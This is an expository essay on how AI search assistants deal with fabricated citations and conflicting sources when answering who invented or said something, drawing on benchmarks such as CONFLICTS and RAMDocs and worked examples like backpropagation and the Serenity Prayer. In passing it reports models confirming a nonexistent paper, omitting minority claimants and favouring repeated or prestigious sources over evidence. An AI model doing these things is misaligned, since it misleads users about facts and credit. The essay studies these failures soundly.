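A false reference can start to look real once it is in print. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books that aren't online, but Tay points out that it also gives an invented paper an entry and a citation count. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in 275 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025, up from 20 in 2024. They warn that some authors may have copied these references from Google Scholar or reference software in good faith.

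Search engines give models the same false evidence. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the reference with 43 citations, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that merely cited the same nonexistent paper. A paid version that reasoned for longer sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake.

There is less evidence that models learn false references in training and repeat them. Topaz and colleagues tested this with the 50 published passages that contained a fabricated reference. The models rarely reproduced that reference and usually invented a new one, and the titles they gave bore little resemblance to the published fakes. For now, false references seem to reappear mainly through search and copying.

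The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit. Other articles had already cited some of the fakes, and some had reached systematic reviews that guide medical care.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries for works they can't match, which protects tools that search only those databases. But a loose matching rule can attach a false reference to a similar real paper and give its authors an undeserved citation. Researchers counting fake references can also miss one that many papers repeat. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing the same title. The paper with 43 citations would probably pass that test.

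## What models do when retrieved sources disagree

Careful writers can disagree about who was first. A source conflict arises when retrieved documents give answers that differ or cannot all be true. A model can report the conflict only if both answers reach its input, and a search system can drop one of them at several earlier stages.

### How a rival disappears between search and answer

When someone asks a search assistant who invented backpropagation, it searches for pages that match the question. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis is about rounding errors and predates the present meaning of "backpropagation", so a search for that word probably won't find it. Pages about the dispute will mention him, but then the model has only other people's accounts of his thesis.

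The system next ranks the pages, often using a language model to reorder the results of a simpler search. Fang, Tao and colleagues tested whether invented publication dates would change the order in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025). Seven models ranked 100 passages for each question. The researchers then dated the top passage 1926, the second 1927 and so on, with the last dated 2025, and had the models rank the list again. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, and one passage moved 95 places.

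These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it look newer. In another test, the models chose between two equally relevant passages. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. Some models reversed about a quarter of their choices, but a few of those choices may have changed even without the dates. The models are also from 2023 and 2024. Still, even a mild preference for new pages is harmful when the best evidence is often the oldest document.

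Many systems give the model only extracts from retrieved pages because whole pages are long. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the query "When did Toyota first come?" Google's snippets offered 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years, which seem to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different parts of Toyota's history, such as its company divisions and its first cars. A model that received only the snippets might report a dispute that doesn't exist, or pick one year and leave out the others.

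Cattan and colleagues therefore took the full text of each page and kept the 512-token passage (a little under 400 words) closest in meaning to the question. This restores much of the context, but it can still select a paragraph about Hinton that echoes the question over one further down the page that names Linnainmaa.

When a model compares retrieved documents, its answer depends partly on how many support each side. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used 200 questions that each had two correct answers and no false documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by up to 8%, apparently because it left out the answer with less support.

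The order of the pages also matters. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the type of conflict differently for 9.4% of questions after the search results were shuffled, compared with 3.4% when it was given identical input twice.

Finally, the model condenses the sources into a few sentences, which can leave out a valid answer. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a response to "Who has the biggest airport?" named King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, the largest by area, but omitted Atlanta's, the busiest by passengers. A summary can omit a claimant to an invention in the same way, since each claimant may be first by a different criterion.

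### Five kinds of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the pages differ. They distinguish five types of disagreement, each with its own expected behaviour. The examples in the right-hand column apply their scheme to disputes over origins.

| Type | Response it calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One direct answer, with no doubts or alternatives | One page dates the *Nature* paper on backpropagation to 1986, another to October 1986 |
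| Complementary information | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | Linnainmaa wrote the calculation down; Rumelhart and colleagues made it known |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | Griewank puts Ostrowski about five years before Linnainmaa; Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa |
| Outdated information | Give the newest information and, if useful, mention the older | Older pages trace the insanity saying to November 1981; newer ones have the October clipping |
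| Misinformation | Disregard the inaccurate source | A page dates Linnainmaa's work to the 1960s |

The annotators separated complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably accept them all. This distinction suits attributions well because people who use different criteria for "first" can usually accept each other's answers, and the definition of conflicting opinions includes a lack of historical consensus. But the annotators gave each question only one type, and the disagreements among sources on backpropagation fit at least three.

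The rule for outdated information works for questions whose answers change, such as how many countries recognise same-sex marriage. The year somebody wrote down an idea doesn't change, although the evidence about it may. Quote Investigator's 2019 update on the insanity saying improved on its 2017 article because someone had found an older newspaper. The garbled copy from 2022 was newer than both but added nothing. For an old event, a model should prefer the account that includes the latest discoveries, which is often but not always the newest page.

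Models may not use page dates much when they classify conflicts. Khatri and colleagues removed every date from the search results, and accuracy did not change significantly for any of the 12 models they tested this way. They suggest the models recognise outdated pages by conflicting values and phrases such as "former" or "as of". A page that repeats an old attribution as fact is unlikely to contain such a phrase.

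The rule for misinformation assumes that the model can tell which source is wrong. If nine pages name Hinton and one names Linnainmaa, the count doesn't show whether the one page is mistaken or is the only one based on the decisive document. A wrong date can also look plausible because it is the correct date for something else, as many wrong dates for inventions are. One question in the benchmark asks when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The season premiered on 4 April 2017, but one page gave 30 May, the date of the last episode.

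### How often models respond appropriately

Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each, to test how models handle conflicting sources. They took the questions from existing collections that tend to produce disagreement. Two annotators with linguistic expertise classified each question independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators could also see a model's answer based on each page alone, and were told to ignore it if it seemed invented. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five.

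The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running the last with and without its extended reasoning mode, Thinking. Given only the question and the pages, the models behaved as expected in 59% to 68% of cases. Having the models classify the conflict before answering raised this rate by an average of 9 percentage points, and telling them the correct type raised it by 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored as follows.

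| Type | Plain prompt | Told the type | Classified first | Classified while answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 87.9% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 90.1% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 94.7% | 83.3% | 78.1% |

Classifying first fixed about 43 answers on conflicting opinions and spoiled about six where the pages agreed. This was an overall gain because the benchmark has so many contested questions. If a service received only these two kinds of question, classifying first would improve its answers overall whenever more than about one question in 11 was contested. This calculation assumes that inventing a dispute is as bad as hiding one, and the loss of six answers could be due to chance.

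The researchers read 40 failed responses and found that when the pages contained conflicting opinions, the model gave one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards it. When the pages agreed or some were merely out of date, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. Checking facts and citations would miss many of these failures, because under every prompt the models included the correct answer at least 86% of the time when there was only one, and the pages supported at least 88% of the models' factual sentences.

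The grading is open to argument. For example, on the query "Where did the style hot dog originated?", a response that described only the Chicago-style hot dog of the 1930s failed, while one that reported the rival claims of Frankfurt and Vienna passed. But the query is garbled, and the user may have been asking about the Chicago style.

Newer results suggest that strict grading accounts for much of the low 36.2% score. Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment on 406 of the questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash without Thinking to write the answers and the same model, with their own prompt, to judge them. On conflicting opinions, 82.4% of its answers passed with a plain prompt and 97.1% passed when it was given the correct type. Across all types, it scored 87.9% with the plain prompt, compared with the 65.7% that Cattan and colleagues had reported for the same model. Two people who checked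 100 of the new answers also passed about 90% of them, so the more lenient grading was not obviously wrong.

Khatri and colleagues found that giving the model the correct type improved its answers under both judges they used. When they gave it its own guess instead, the answers improved by 3.7 points under one judge and showed no significant difference under the other. An ordinary system has to guess the type, so it is still unclear how much it gains from classifying first.

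The guesses are often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type correctly for 61.3% of the 406 questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 70.0%. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. The study also tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They scored between 50.0% and 67.0% and cost at most 41 cents per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of the 11, sending the quarter of questions with the least confident answers to Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a combined accuracy statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini 3.8 Flash for every question, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

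A single dissenting page is hard to detect. In 96 cases where the pages had agreed, Khatri and colleagues rewrote one page in each to state a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 52.1% of these altered sets as misinformation and 28.1% as having no conflict. Overlooking a false page may do no harm, but a lone page that names a forgotten inventor fits the same pattern, and a model that overlooks it would omit a claimant.

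### What makes a page persuasive

In early tests, models favored text that closely resembled the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and supplied one web paragraph for each side. They measured a paragraph's win rate as how often the model's answer agreed with it when it was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders. Adding a line saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral generally left it unchanged or lowered it.

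Those models, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now old, and even then, similarity between question and paragraph did not predict GPT-4's choices as it did the other models'. If newer models still somewhat favor text that resembles the question, a page headed "Who invented backpropagation?" has an advantage over Linnainmaa's thesis because of its wording, regardless of which is better evidence.

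Later studies looked at who makes a claim and how often it appears. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used fictional people, buildings and companies, so that models could not know the answers. They gave 13 open models two tables that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, first without sources and then with them. For an answer $A$, they measured

$$P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

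which isolates the effect of the source from any preference for the answer itself. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and 11 of the 13 favoured both over private individuals and social media accounts.

When a social media account's table appeared twice and a government agency's appeared once, all 13 models reversed this order and preferred the repeated claim. Repeating the table shifted their preference by 30 percentage points on average, even though both copies came from the same account. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts each had a table, but only 6 when the same two accounts were named above a single table.

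Repeating the same account adds no evidence, while a second independent account can add a lot. The models responded in nearly the opposite way, strongly to repeated text and weakly to an additional source. Telling them not to count repetition reduced the effect but mostly did not restore their original preferences. Eight of the 13 models also gave "Can't be answered" a probability below 10%, although nothing in the unattributed tables could settle the question. The models had no chance to reason step by step, so the results may not carry over to assistants that do.

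With real sources, the name alone can determine which article a model chooses. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models equivalent articles under different source names. Some preferences made sense, such as choosing a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health but 19% when it was computer vision. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle. Prompts telling models to disregard the source had little effect.

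Models' preferences for certain sources can outweigh the content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that search and choose on a user's behalf. When an item from a preferred source competed with one from a disfavoured source, the models chose it about two-thirds of the time even though it met one fewer requirement. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the item that met fewer requirements. Hiding the source or supplying information missing from the item's description weakened the preference.

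Reputation is a sensible guide when two pages are otherwise equal. It helps less in deciding who had an idea first, because a well-known outlet may be repeating someone else's mistake, as the BBC did with spinach, and the record that settles the question may be a student's thesis.

### Giving each document its own advocate

Wang and colleagues designed a method called MADAM-RAG to protect answers that have little support. It assigns each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, and has the agents debate:

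1. Each agent answers the question using only its own document.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's text and either keeps or revises its own answer.
4. The aggregator and agents continue in this way until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

In their example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third contains a planted date, 1998. The aggregator should keep the first two dates, because they belong to different people, and reject 1998. If all the documents were in one prompt, a model could easily overlook the professor's single page.

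The researchers assembled RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions, to test the method. On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, and 1.7 of the documents are false or irrelevant. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. The table compares MADAM-RAG with Astute RAG and with putting all the documents in one prompt. Astute RAG is an earlier method that groups documents by whether they agree and answers from the most reliable group.

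| Model | One prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

Debate scores between 1.8 and 5.6 points higher than the better alternative, but even the best score is low. Debate helped more on a simpler test with one right answer and some false documents, where it raised Qwen's score from 44.6% to 57.7%. Three full rounds of debate over ten pages take 33 model calls instead of one.

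Debate helped when one valid answer had more documents than the other. As the imbalance grew, MADAM-RAG's score fell less than those of the other methods. False documents were a bigger problem. When the researchers added up to three false documents to questions with two valid answers, the other methods' scores fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained higher than theirs.

The aggregator made answers more precise but omitted slightly more of the valid ones. Wang and colleagues prefer this trade-off because including a falsehood may do more harm than omitting a correct answer. In a disputed attribution, however, omitting a correct answer can mean leaving out a claimant. The procedure also doesn't check where the documents came from, so nine copies of one newspaper story would get nine agents.

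### Detecting the conflict and weighing the sources

Other systems check for conflicts before they write an answer. Some conflicts are hard to detect because contradictory statements can be very similar in meaning. "Linnainmaa invented backpropagation" and "Hinton invented backpropagation" differ only in the name, so a general-purpose similarity measure may score them as near-duplicates.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, train two encoders, which are models that turn text into lists of numbers. One gives similar lists to statements on the same subject, even if they conflict, and the other does so only if the statements assert the same fact. Their system, TCR, passes both comparisons to the answering model, along with an estimate of whether that model could answer from memory. On a test of detecting conflicts, where missed conflicts and false alarms both lower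 the score, TCR scored 84.3 out of 100, against 71.2 for prompting alone.

TCR mainly addresses conflicts between what a model learned in training and what it retrieves, such as when it learned to credit Hinton with an idea but retrieves a page crediting Linnainmaa. It is less clear how well TCR would handle questions of origin, because its published formula compares the retrieved text with the question, and "Who invented backpropagation?" names no inventor for a page to contradict. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, instead train models to assess each document and name the type of conflict in writing before answering.

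*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of retrieved documents, so five documents require ten comparisons. A small classifier labels whether each pair conflicts and whether the conflict is factual, temporal or a matter of opinion. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, a language model is used instead. The classifier handled 73% of pairs alone, which cut costs by 62%, but accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 95.1% when the language model was used for every pair.

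The response then depends on the type. For a conflict of opinion, the system presents every view with its source, and for a temporal conflict it prefers the newest document. For a factual conflict, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system gives the most weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. If $p_{ij}$ is document $i$'s share of the total score on criterion $j$, and there are $m$ documents, the weight $w_j$ is

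$$w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}, \qquad \text{where } E_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\log_m \frac{1}{p_{ij}}$$

When all documents score alike on a criterion, $E_j$ is 1 and the weight is zero. The system then ranks each document by

$$C_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

where $D_i^+$ is its distance from an imaginary document with the best score on every criterion, and $D_i^-$ its distance from one with the worst.

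The system's selection method chose the source that people had judged correct in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. On three sets of questions, the whole system's answers were correct 5 to 6 percentage points more often than those of the best alternative. A language model graded the answers and seems to have scored the system's format more highly, since removing the system's notes about conflicts lowered the scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

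The weights measure how well a criterion separates documents, which isn't the same as how well it identifies the true one. Authority came out at 0.312 and recency at 0.245. Suppose the system compares Linnainmaa's thesis, with 0.9 for authority and 0 for recency, with a new web page that gets 0.6 and 1, and they tie on everything else. The thesis leads by $0.3 \times 0.312 \approx 0.094$ on authority and trails by 0.245 on recency. Its rank is then

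$$C = \frac{0.094}{0.245 + 0.094} \approx 0.28$$

against 0.72 for the web page. The thesis loses because it is old, which is exactly what makes it good evidence about 1970. Scoring the date of the record behind each page, and treating earlier as better when the question is who was first, would reverse the result.

If the system classified the conflict as temporal, it would follow the newest page and leave out the thesis. It would include the thesis only if it classified the disagreement as one of opinion and presented both sides, but opinion is the type that the classifier identifies least reliably.

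## How a calibrated answer should be worded

Once a model has Linnainmaa's thesis and the pages that contradict it, it still has to write something a person will read. It can report up to six things: the best-supported claimant, the criterion by which that person was first, the earliest known evidence, the main rival, the reason the sources differ, and what the model checked itself. For backpropagation, all six fit into a paragraph:

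> Seppo Linnainmaa was the first person known to have written down the calculation behind backpropagation, in his 1970 master's thesis. Gerardi Ostrowski may have used it about five years earlier, but I know of no document from that time. Many sources name Geoffrey Hinton instead, because his 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made the method popular. I read two histories of the subject but not the thesis itself.

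Most people who ask want a shorter answer than this. A one-sentence version could be "Seppo Linnainmaa wrote down backpropagation first, in 1970, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous in 1986." The criterion needs no separate explanation because the verb gives it. "Wrote down", "published", "patented" and "named" are claims someone can check, whereas "invented" could mean any of them.

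| Part | In one sentence | In a report |
|---|---|---|
| Best-supported claimant | Yes, if there is one | Yes, with how far the evidence favours them |
| Criterion | Yes, in the verb | Yes, with who was first by the other criteria |
| Earliest known evidence | The year | The document, its date and how secure the date is |
| Main rival | If informed people support them by this criterion, or the asker probably expects the name | Every documented claimant with a serious case |
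| Why sources differ | Usually not | Yes |
| What the model checked | If it answered from memory and a mistake would be costly | Yes, document by document |

A report should give the reason for the disagreement because the reader will meet other sources later. A reader who knows that the 1986 paper popularised the method can understand why a web page credits Hinton, which a list of names wouldn't explain. A report should also separate the documents the model opened from those it knows only through other people's accounts, since both look the same in a reference list. Rekdal's "Hamblin, cited in Larsson" is the honest form for a model that can't open Hamblin's article, although it was lazy for a researcher who could.

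Models can easily leave out names when they write short answers. When Berman and colleagues asked for single sentences, some models omitted an author whom the prompt had named. A model that has to shorten an answer should cut adjectives rather than names.

### How reference works word it

The *Oxford English Dictionary* prints dated quotations and mostly avoids saying who coined a word. Examining the OED, a research project on the dictionary, defines a "first quotation" as the earliest one cited in an entry, so the word itself may be much older. Readers tend to take the quotation as a stronger claim than that. *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary* (2023) describes the record of earliest use as part of the dictionary's "mythos of authority", although the editors have been re-researching the earliest evidence for every entry since 2000. Oxford University Press also asks the public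 for help, through a form called *Antedatings and other evidence*.

The dates also depend on where people looked. Examining the OED's *First quotations* explains that the more quotations the dictionary gathered from a period, the more first uses its editors found there, a pattern Schäfer had noted in 1980. A chart of first quotations by decade therefore reflects both how inventive English speakers were and what the dictionary's readers read. When the first quotation is from Shakespeare, a model should write "first recorded in Shakespeare" rather than "Shakespeare coined the word", which the entry doesn't support.

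Quote Investigator tries to name a saying's author, but treats that question separately from the date of the earliest appearance it has found. Its articles list the saying's dated appearances, so a reader can see which document would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. When there is no real evidence for any candidate, as with the saying that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, it gives the date and doesn't name an author.

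Wikipedia has to describe disputes in continuous prose, which is closer to a model's job. Under its policy on due weight, editors should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A second rule is that they should state uncontested facts directly and attribute contested claims in the text to whoever makes them. According to the guideline on citing sources, attribution can also mislead. Its example is a sentence in which Charles Darwin says that humans evolved through natural selection but John Smith writes that they arrived in pods from Mars. Attributing both claims gives the impression that the two views have equal standing.

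A model should say who holds each view when sources disagree, as in "Griewank puts Ostrowski first, while Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa." It should not write "According to Schmidhuber, Hinton did not invent backpropagation," because Hinton agrees, and the attribution makes the claim sound disputed.

Wikipedia's due weight policy gives views space according to their prominence in published sources. This works less well for attributions than for most subjects, because sources that copy a claim add to its prominence. Wikipedia also bars editors from original research, so an old thesis that no secondary source discusses would get no space. That restriction makes sense for an encyclopedia written by anonymous volunteers, but a model doesn't have to accept it. If a model prefers a single document to the published consensus, it should name the document and say what it contains, so that someone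 can check.

### What developers ask for

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Its October 2025 version ranks the outcomes of an uncertain question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025).

The ranking becomes a rule for wording once the outcomes have values. Let a confident right answer be worth 1, a hedged right answer $h$, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer $-c$ and a confident wrong answer $-C$. A model with confidence $p$ in a name should then state it plainly if

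$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C-c}{1-h}$$

and should prefer a hedged answer to none if $p/(1-p) > c/h$. OpenAI gives no values, but take $h = 0.8$, $c = 0.5$ and $C = 2$. The model should give the name plainly above 88% confidence, hedge between 38% and 88%, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. If a confident mistake costs 5 instead of 2, because the name is going on a monument, say, the upper threshold rises to about 96%. OpenAI likewise asks for more explicit uncertainty when a mistake would do more harm.

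The ranking has no obvious place for a correct report of a dispute. If historians do disagree, "Historians disagree about who conceived it" is a confident, correct answer to a slightly different question, even though it sounds like a hedge. A model that treated this answer as a hedge would give it too rarely when it knew the history well and too often when it didn't.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles a contested attribution. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither has officially confirmed the reason. OpenAI rejects both a reply that states a motive as fact and one that says it's hard to know and everything is speculation. The approved reply gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

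In another example, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking the user to clarify before answering counts as a violation. "Who invented radio?" is similarly ambiguous, and a model can pick the most likely criterion for inventing radio, name it and answer.

When a subject has several perspectives, OpenAI wants each view to get attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but the view that Hinton invented backpropagation was widely accepted with almost no evidence. When they conflict on a question about the past, the answer should follow the evidence, and the popular view deserves a mention mainly because the reader has probably heard it.

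OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the document, from August 2026, that clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "When did Einstein define insanity?" The notes also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant as reducing unnecessary caveats. That could help with attributions if it removes phrases like "it is important to note", which readers can usually do without, but not if it also removes "first recorded in", which can look like a caveat but is the substance of the answer.

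Anthropic relies less on specific rules because, according to its announcement of a new constitution for its model Claude, rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Most of the constitution, published in January 2026, instead gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. It asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, to be balanced where informed people disagree, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Neither company specifies how much evidence makes a case clear, which is the difficult part with most attributions.

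OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both describe goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) treats the Spec as a target rather than a description of how models already behave, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution.

### One name, every name or none

The three serious positions on contested attributions are that a model should name one person when the evidence clearly favors them, always show the dispute, or leave attribution to scholars.

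Naming one person gives people what they asked for. Merton's hypothesis implies that nearly every discovery has a rival claimant, so a model that mentioned them all would almost never give a plain answer. Most of those rivals have weak cases, and putting one next to the leading claimant creates false balance. But the model has to judge when the evidence clearly favours one person, and its recall favours famous names. It could assign a high probability to Banting as the discoverer of insulin because its training data included little about Paulescu. Even a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong in up to about one in eight answers if it stated every name above 88% probability without qualification, and readers would see no sign of the uncertainty.

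One argument for always mentioning the dispute is that readers can't ask about a claimant they have never heard of. Answers also get copied into homework, articles and web pages, so one omission can lead to many others. Naming a rival claimant usually takes one clause. OpenAI's honesty rules partly support this position, because they classify deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission.

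A model shouldn't hedge every attribution. If it marks a hundred as disputed and informed people dispute only twenty, readers can't tell from the label which twenty. Constant hedging also makes answers tiring to read. A sentence in which someone "may arguably have been among the first to propose" something contains several hedges and no date, and a reader will either ignore the hedges or give up.

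*Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (Radu and Rocher, 2026) argues that people must keep this responsibility. A citation credits someone, places a claim within earlier research and lets others examine it. An author who cites a famous figure and overlooks the original source credits the wrong person and shows a poor grasp of the field. This mostly harms people whose work already gets too few citations, including women, amateurs and beginners. A language model cannot be held accountable for any of this, so researchers who use its text have to answer for every claim and make sure the original authors get credit.

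As a rule for scholars, this is hard to fault. Radu and Rocher's letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is about research and universities, and they don't ask models to refuse questions about inventors. If a model did refuse, a parent helping with homework on insulin would probably take the first name on a search page rather than consult a historian of medicine. OpenAI makes a similar point about controversial topics generally, saying that refusing to discuss one "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Scholars also get attributions wrong, as Sutton did with Hamblin.

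If one person has the strongest claim by a stated criterion and no informed source backs anyone else by it, the model should give the name plainly. If a rival has documented support, the model should name the leader first and mention the rival in a clause. If nobody has a clear lead, it should say that the attribution is disputed and give the main claimants and the evidence for each. In all three cases, it should include a date or document that a scholar could check.

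### What readers make of a hedge

Accurate wording can still mislead if people don't read it as the writer intended. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

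When a model is asked about an attribution, "I'm not sure" describes the model's own knowledge, while "it's not clear" seems to describe the historical record, though people also say it when they haven't looked. "I don't remember which year" and "Griewank and Schmidhuber disagree" are both better because they make clear who is uncertain.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. Readers therefore take a name given without a hedge as a confident answer, even if the model would have given a different name if asked again.

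Length can have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident although the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved. Three paragraphs about Banting's summer in the laboratory could make his claim over Paulescu's seem stronger without adding evidence about who was first.

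Research on human writers suggests that numbers are easier to interpret than words. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the United Nations climate panel. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but readers typically chose values much closer to 50%. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a statement in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

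This is in some tension with OpenAI's default, which is to use ordinary phrases and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. For attributions, though, the default seems about right, because a figure such as 75% for a historical claim looks like a measurement but usually rests on guesses. Dates can give much of the same precision, and the reader can check them, as in "In print by October 1981, nine years before anyone is known to have credited Einstein." None of these experiments used disputed attributions, so it is uncertain how far their results apply here.

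### The Serenity Prayer at four dates

The Serenity Prayer asks God for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, the courage to change what one can, and the wisdom to know the difference. Alcoholics Anonymous spread it around the world. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr said he wrote it, though he allowed that it might have been "spooking around for years, even centuries". His daughter, Elisabeth Sifton, wrote in a 2003 book that he composed it for a church service in Massachusetts in the summer of 1943. That date was already doubtful, because Alcoholics Anonymous had reported finding the prayer in 1941 or 1942.

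In the *Yale Alumni Magazine* in July 2008, Fred Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, questioned whether Reinhold Niebuhr wrote the Serenity Prayer. He had searched newspaper databases and found close versions from 1936 on. They came from women in civic and educational work in several parts of the United States, and none credited Niebuhr. Shapiro thought that Niebuhr had probably picked up the prayer unconsciously from something already in circulation. Niebuhr's daughter, Elisabeth Sifton, replied that her father had preached and lectured all over the country in those years, often to the kinds of groups these women belonged to.

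The clippings disproved the 1943 date, but they were weaker evidence about who wrote the prayer. If Niebuhr had used it in sermons in the early 1930s, people would have repeated it without his name, as they do with most good lines from sermons.

In 2009 Stephen Goranson, who worked at Duke University's library, found a 1937 Christian student newsletter that credited the prayer to Niebuhr. Shapiro accepted that this made Niebuhr's authorship considerably more likely. In 2014 he reported older evidence in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. It came from the diary of Winnifred Wygal, an official of the Young Women's Christian Association (YWCA) who had studied with Niebuhr. Her entry for 31 October 1932 quotes Niebuhr and includes a sentence with two of the prayer's three parts. She published a full version in March 1933 and credited the prayer to Niebuhr in a 1940 book. Shapiro then favoured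 Niebuhr as the author.

Rough odds show how the wording should have changed. The odds start at about 9 to 1 for Niebuhr, based on his own word and his family's. Finding only unattributed early versions was perhaps three times as likely if someone else wrote the prayer, which reduces the odds to 3 to 1. The 1937 newsletter raises them by perhaps a factor of 2, to 6 to 1, since Niebuhr was well known by then and people credit stray sayings to well-known people. Wygal's evidence raises them by more, perhaps a factor of 10, to 60 to 1, because she is the most likely alternative author and she credited him.

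| Date of the answer | Confidence in Niebuhr | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2008 | 90% | "Reinhold Niebuhr wrote it, probably by the early 1940s. His daughter says 1943, but Alcoholics Anonymous seems to have had it earlier." |
| August 2008 | 75% | "Probably Reinhold Niebuhr, who said he wrote it, but Fred Shapiro has found versions from 1936 onwards that don't name him, and doubts that he was the author." |
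| December 2009 | 86% | "Probably Reinhold Niebuhr. A student newsletter credited him in 1937, a year after the oldest version found so far." |
| 2014 onwards | 98% | "Reinhold Niebuhr, by the early 1930s. Winnifred Wygal, who had studied with him, wrote down part of it in October 1932." |

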